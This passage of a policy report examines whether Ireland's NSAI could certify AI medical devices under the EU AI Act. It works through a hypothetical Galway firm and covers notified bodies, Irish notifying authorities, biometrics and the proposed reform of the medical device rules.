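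The European Commission defends itself by saying that it checks the work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them or vote. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and a member state such as Ireland can formally object to one after citation.

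These checks do not answer the complaint about secrecy. The Commission told the campaigners in August 2025 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Without that information, it would struggle to check for itself whether the membership was balanced. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

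There is only indirect evidence of who sits on Ireland's national committee. The roadmap describes the committee's expertise and leadership roles but does not list its members or their employers. Researchers take part, since ADAPT contributes to the European and international committees through NSAI. When JTC 21 met in Dublin, Larkin spoke of NSAI's "experts from across Irish industry". The Top Team was a separate group, so its mix of members does not show the committee's. NSAI could publish a list of members' affiliations without waiting for Brussels, which would let Irish readers judge the committee's balance.

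## Certifying an AI medical device: NSAI as a possible notified body

Suppose a small firm in Galway has developed software that marks possible tumours on lung CT scans for a radiologist to check. The firm wants to sell it from autumn 2028, after the high-risk rules for products begin to apply. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that informs a diagnosis falls into the medium or high risk classes, and a notified body must check it before sale. Because the MDR is a Section A law and requires this third-party assessment, the software is also high-risk under the AI Act. Most devices in the MDR's lowest class need no notified body, so AI in them is not high-risk on this ground.

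### What the firm files and who checks it

The firm needs only one notified body because Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the check of the AI requirements part of the MDR assessment. The firm can combine the documents for both laws in one technical file and add the AI procedures to the quality management system it already needs as a device manufacturer.

The medical part of the file must show that the software is safe and finds tumours in the patients it is meant for. In the AI part, the firm explains how it built and tested the software: where the training scans came from, who labelled them, how accuracy varies between scanners and groups of patients, what the software records, and how a radiologist can overrule it. A small firm may use a simplified form for the AI Act's documentation, which the notified body must accept, but it must still provide the full MDR documentation.

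| Stage | What the firm does | Who checks | Authority behind the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Submits its technical file and quality management procedures | Notified body | Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA), if the notified body is Irish |
| Launch | Declares conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the device | The firm itself | HPRA, as market surveillance authority |
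| After sale | Reports serious incidents | HPRA | HPRA |
| Later versions | Submits significant changes for approval | Notified body | HPRA, if the notified body is Irish |

Besides reading the file, the notified body has access to the training and test data under Annex VII of the AI Act. If it is not satisfied with the firm's tests, it can demand more or run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the firm must retrain the software before applying again. The Galway firm could face this if nearly all its scans came from one hospital with one make of scanner.

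The 2026 amendments clarified that the notified body must also assess the firm's quality management system for AI and keep auditing it after issuing the certificate. Their preamble describes this as a technical correction, but it adds recurring work for certifiers. The amendments also let makers of Section A products test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before certification. The Galway firm could try its software in a hospital, provided it also followed the MDR's rules on clinical studies.

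The firm could consult the EU Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on combining the two procedures (MDCG, 2025). The guidance predates the 2026 amendments, so the firm would have to compare it with the current Article 43.

The firm may choose a notified body in any member state. If it chose a German one, a German authority would oversee that body, while the HPRA would still supervise the software on the Irish market.

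### Ireland's four notifying authorities

Regulation 5 of S.I. 366 of 2025, in the Irish Statute Book, divides the supervision of certifiers by product:

- The enterprise minister is responsible for machinery, toys, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, personal protective equipment and gas appliances.
- The transport minister is responsible for recreational boats and cableways.
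- The HPRA is responsible for medical devices, including laboratory and home tests.
- ComReg is responsible for radio equipment.

Article 28 of the AI Act bars a notifying authority from selling consultancy or offering any service that certifiers perform. NSAI certifies products for a fee, so it would have to give up that business to become a notifying authority. Supervising only toy certifiers, for example, would probably not help, because the ban also covers products the authority is not responsible for.

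Article 28's rule against conflicts of interest could cause a different problem if NSAI wanted to certify AI in toys or lifts, because the enterprise minister would be judging the competence of an agency of his own department. The problem does not arise with medical devices, because the HPRA is a separate agency under the health minister.

The HPRA supervises both the notified bodies that certify medical devices and the devices on the market. This should help it notice if the same notified body has certified several faulty products. It could also make the HPRA slower to criticise a notified body it approved itself.

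INAB, the accreditation board, has no role under regulation 5. It could still be involved when NSAI applies for designation, because an applicant can use an accreditation certificate as evidence that it meets the requirements. An applicant can rely on other documents instead, but the Commission and the other member states then have two months to object after the HPRA notifies the new body, rather than two weeks.

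### NSAI's present status

NSAI became a notified body under the MDR in February 2020, the eleventh in the EU and the first in Ireland (Brennan, 2020, *Ireland’s NSAI Designated as 11th Notified Body Under MDR*). Medtech Insight's *Total Number Of IVD Regulation Designations Reaches 10* reported that NSAI later became the tenth body designated under the sister regulation on in-vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood, with a specialisation in self-tests. NSAI's website lists no notified body work under any other Section A law.

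The 2020 designation covers active devices that are not implanted. The MDR treats software as an active device, so the Galway firm's product belongs in this broad group. But designations also specify narrower product types, so the firm should check NSAI's entry in the Commission's database of notified bodies before applying.

NSAI does not appear to have announced applying for or receiving a designation under the AI Act, and the Act is not on its list. This is weak evidence that it has done neither, since the list is undated and a certifier can apply without telling the public.

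### The route through Article 43(3)

A body already notified for medical devices may be able to assess AI before it has a designation under the AI Act. Article 43(3) allows this if the assessment for its existing notification also covered four paragraphs of Article 31:

- Paragraph 4 requires it to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system.
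- Paragraph 5 bars it and its staff from designing, developing, marketing or using the systems, and from consultancy that could compromise their judgement.
- Paragraph 10 requires professional integrity and competence in the field.
- Paragraph 11 requires enough permanent staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the Act's requirements, and who can judge the work of any subcontractors.

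The rules on independence should cause NSAI little trouble, because the MDR has similar ones. Paragraph 11, on staff expertise, is harder to meet. NSAI received its MDR designation more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the original assessment cannot have tested its staff's knowledge of the Act, though a later reassessment might have. The amended article requires evidence from the existing notification, so NSAI could not meet the requirement just by declaring that it now has qualified staff.

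According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, bodies have this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026. On this reading, it would expire in January 2028, six months before any manufacturer had to comply, and would help only those that wanted an early assessment.

The article sets a January 2028 deadline for seeking designation but no end date for the power, which suggests that a body that applies in time can keep using the power while the authority considers its application. This seems the better reading because the article is binding and the preamble is not, but the Galway firm would be taking a risk if it planned its launch around that reading. A body that misses the deadline can apply later, but presumably could not assess AI in the meantime.

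### Applying for full designation

NSAI would apply to the HPRA for designation. The 2026 amendments allow a certifier to make one application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for this. Even if it does not, NSAI could reuse documents from its existing designations. One designation under the AI Act would cover all the Section A laws for which NSAI is notified, so it would not have to apply separately for medical devices and in-vitro diagnostics.

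The designation would also be limited by a new system of codes, which describes what each body may assess. Some codes refer to the product law and others to the type of AI technology, so NSAI would need the code for medical devices and any technology code that applies to software like the Galway firm's.

Before the amendments, *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the European association of medical device certifiers, Team-NB, proposed a simpler solution: relying on Article 43(3) and extending the existing codes for medical software to cover the AI Act's requirements. This would have been quicker for Team-NB's members, but the technology codes show whether a certifier can assess both the AI and conventional software. A reviewer who can trace an error in ordinary program code may not know how to judge whether a set of training scans is representative.

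NSAI has a commercial reason to apply even if AI brings it few new customers. The AI requirements are part of the MDR assessment, so a manufacturer could hardly use NSAI for the medical requirements and another body for the AI ones. Without the power to assess AI, NSAI could lose existing clients when they add AI to their devices.

### Too few certifiers

Team-NB warned the Commission in October 2025 that a shortage of bodies able to review AI devices could hold back the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would benefit from easier designation, but they also knew from experience how long it can take. NSAI became the eleventh notified body under the MDR when the regulation was almost three years old and due to apply in three months. The EU then postponed the start by a year, mainly because of the pandemic.

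The shortage continued after the MDR took effect in May 2021. In its December 2025 proposal to reform the medical device rules, the European Commission named the limited capacity of notified bodies as one reason essential devices had been at risk of disappearing from the market. The EU responded to that risk by extending the deadline for manufacturers of older devices to obtain new certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class.

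The Galway firm would therefore reach the front of the queue at a bad time, because notified bodies will be finishing the older devices just as the AI rules for products begin. In June 2026 the European Association of Nuclear Medicine, whose members use and develop medical software, was already complaining that certifying software took too long and cost too much, and it asked the EU to increase the capacity of notified bodies (EANM, 2026).

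NSAI could relieve some of this pressure in Ireland, but only if it can find the staff. It would recruit from the same small pool of AI specialists as the fifteen Irish authorities and the companies whose products it wants to certify. Designation alone would not guarantee the Galway firm an early appointment.

### Biometric systems

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III that can involve a notified body. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions. Systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone, are not high-risk.

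Regulation 5 of S.I. 366 covers only Section A products, so it names no notifying authority for biometrics. The 2026 Act does not seem to name one either, since it defines the competent authorities by reference to the 2025 regulations. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment describes the 2026 amendment to those regulations, S.I. 405, as designating further market surveillance authorities and does not mention notifying authorities. Unless S.I. 405 does more than the Department describes, an Irish certifier that wants to assess biometric systems has no authority in Ireland to apply to.

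The gap could matter sooner than the arrangements for medical devices, because the Annex III rules start eight months earlier. If the remaining harmonised standards are not ready by then and no common specifications replace them, every provider of biometric systems will need an outside assessment.

Irish providers could use a notified body in another member state, so the gap would mainly harm Irish certifiers. It would not affect biometric systems for the police or immigration authorities, because the Data Protection Commission would check those.

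The 2026 amendments created another possible source of work for NSAI. When a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment. The Office must delegate the assessment to notified bodies, which the company pays directly. NSAI could take part only if its designation covered biometrics.

Some systems are both biometric and medical. For example, software that looks for signs of depression in a patient's face could be both an emotion recognition system and a medical device. Under the amendments, if the device comes under a Section A law, the provider follows that law's procedure. NSAI would then need the medical device code, and the missing authority for biometrics would not prevent it from certifying the device.

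### Machinery and the plan for medical devices

The move of machinery to Section B also means that its certifiers will work under the machinery law and will not need a designation under the AI Act. The enterprise minister will presumably have no AI Act certifiers for machinery to supervise. The matching AI requirements in the machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act. NSAI loses little from the change, because machinery is not among the areas it lists.

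In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the MDR and the in-vitro diagnostics regulation to Section B too. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the AI Act would then apply to these products only to a very limited extent. The Digital Omnibus did not make this change. After the political agreement on the Omnibus in May, Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) noted that manufacturers still had to comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations.

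The European Parliament's health committee voted on the medical device reform on 3 December 2026. Its changes "largely retain the original proposal", according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German certifiers, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The warning suggests that the move to Section B survived in some form. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a final text.

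Certifiers have a commercial interest in mandatory checks, but the warning should be taken seriously. The MDR already requires evidence that a device is safe and works, so a second set of rules may duplicate paperwork. But the MDR was not written with training data or automatic logging in mind. Morgan Lewis expects AI requirements to appear in the medical device laws, the Commission's implementing acts or guidance. Guidance would protect patients less reliably, because manufacturers do not have to follow it.

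After the move, the Galway firm would have to comply with one law instead of two, and the same notified body could check its software. NSAI would assess any new AI requirements under its existing MDR designation, and the HPRA would still supervise it. NSAI would still need people who understand AI, but it would have little reason to seek a designation under the AI Act, because medical devices and in-vitro diagnostics are the only Section A products NSAI lists. Its main remaining work under the Act would be assessing biometric systems.

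The reform could also remove some software from NSAI's remit. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that the reform includes changes to how the MDR classifies medical software. If software like the Galway firm's fell into the lowest class, it would generally need no notified body and would no longer be high-risk as a medical device.

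NSAI may have to decide whether to apply for designation before it knows whether the reform will pass. If it waits and medical devices stay in Section A, it could miss the January 2028 deadline and be unable to assess AI when the rules start. If it applies early and the reform passes, it will have paid for a designation it hardly needs, although the specialists it hired would still be useful under the MDR.
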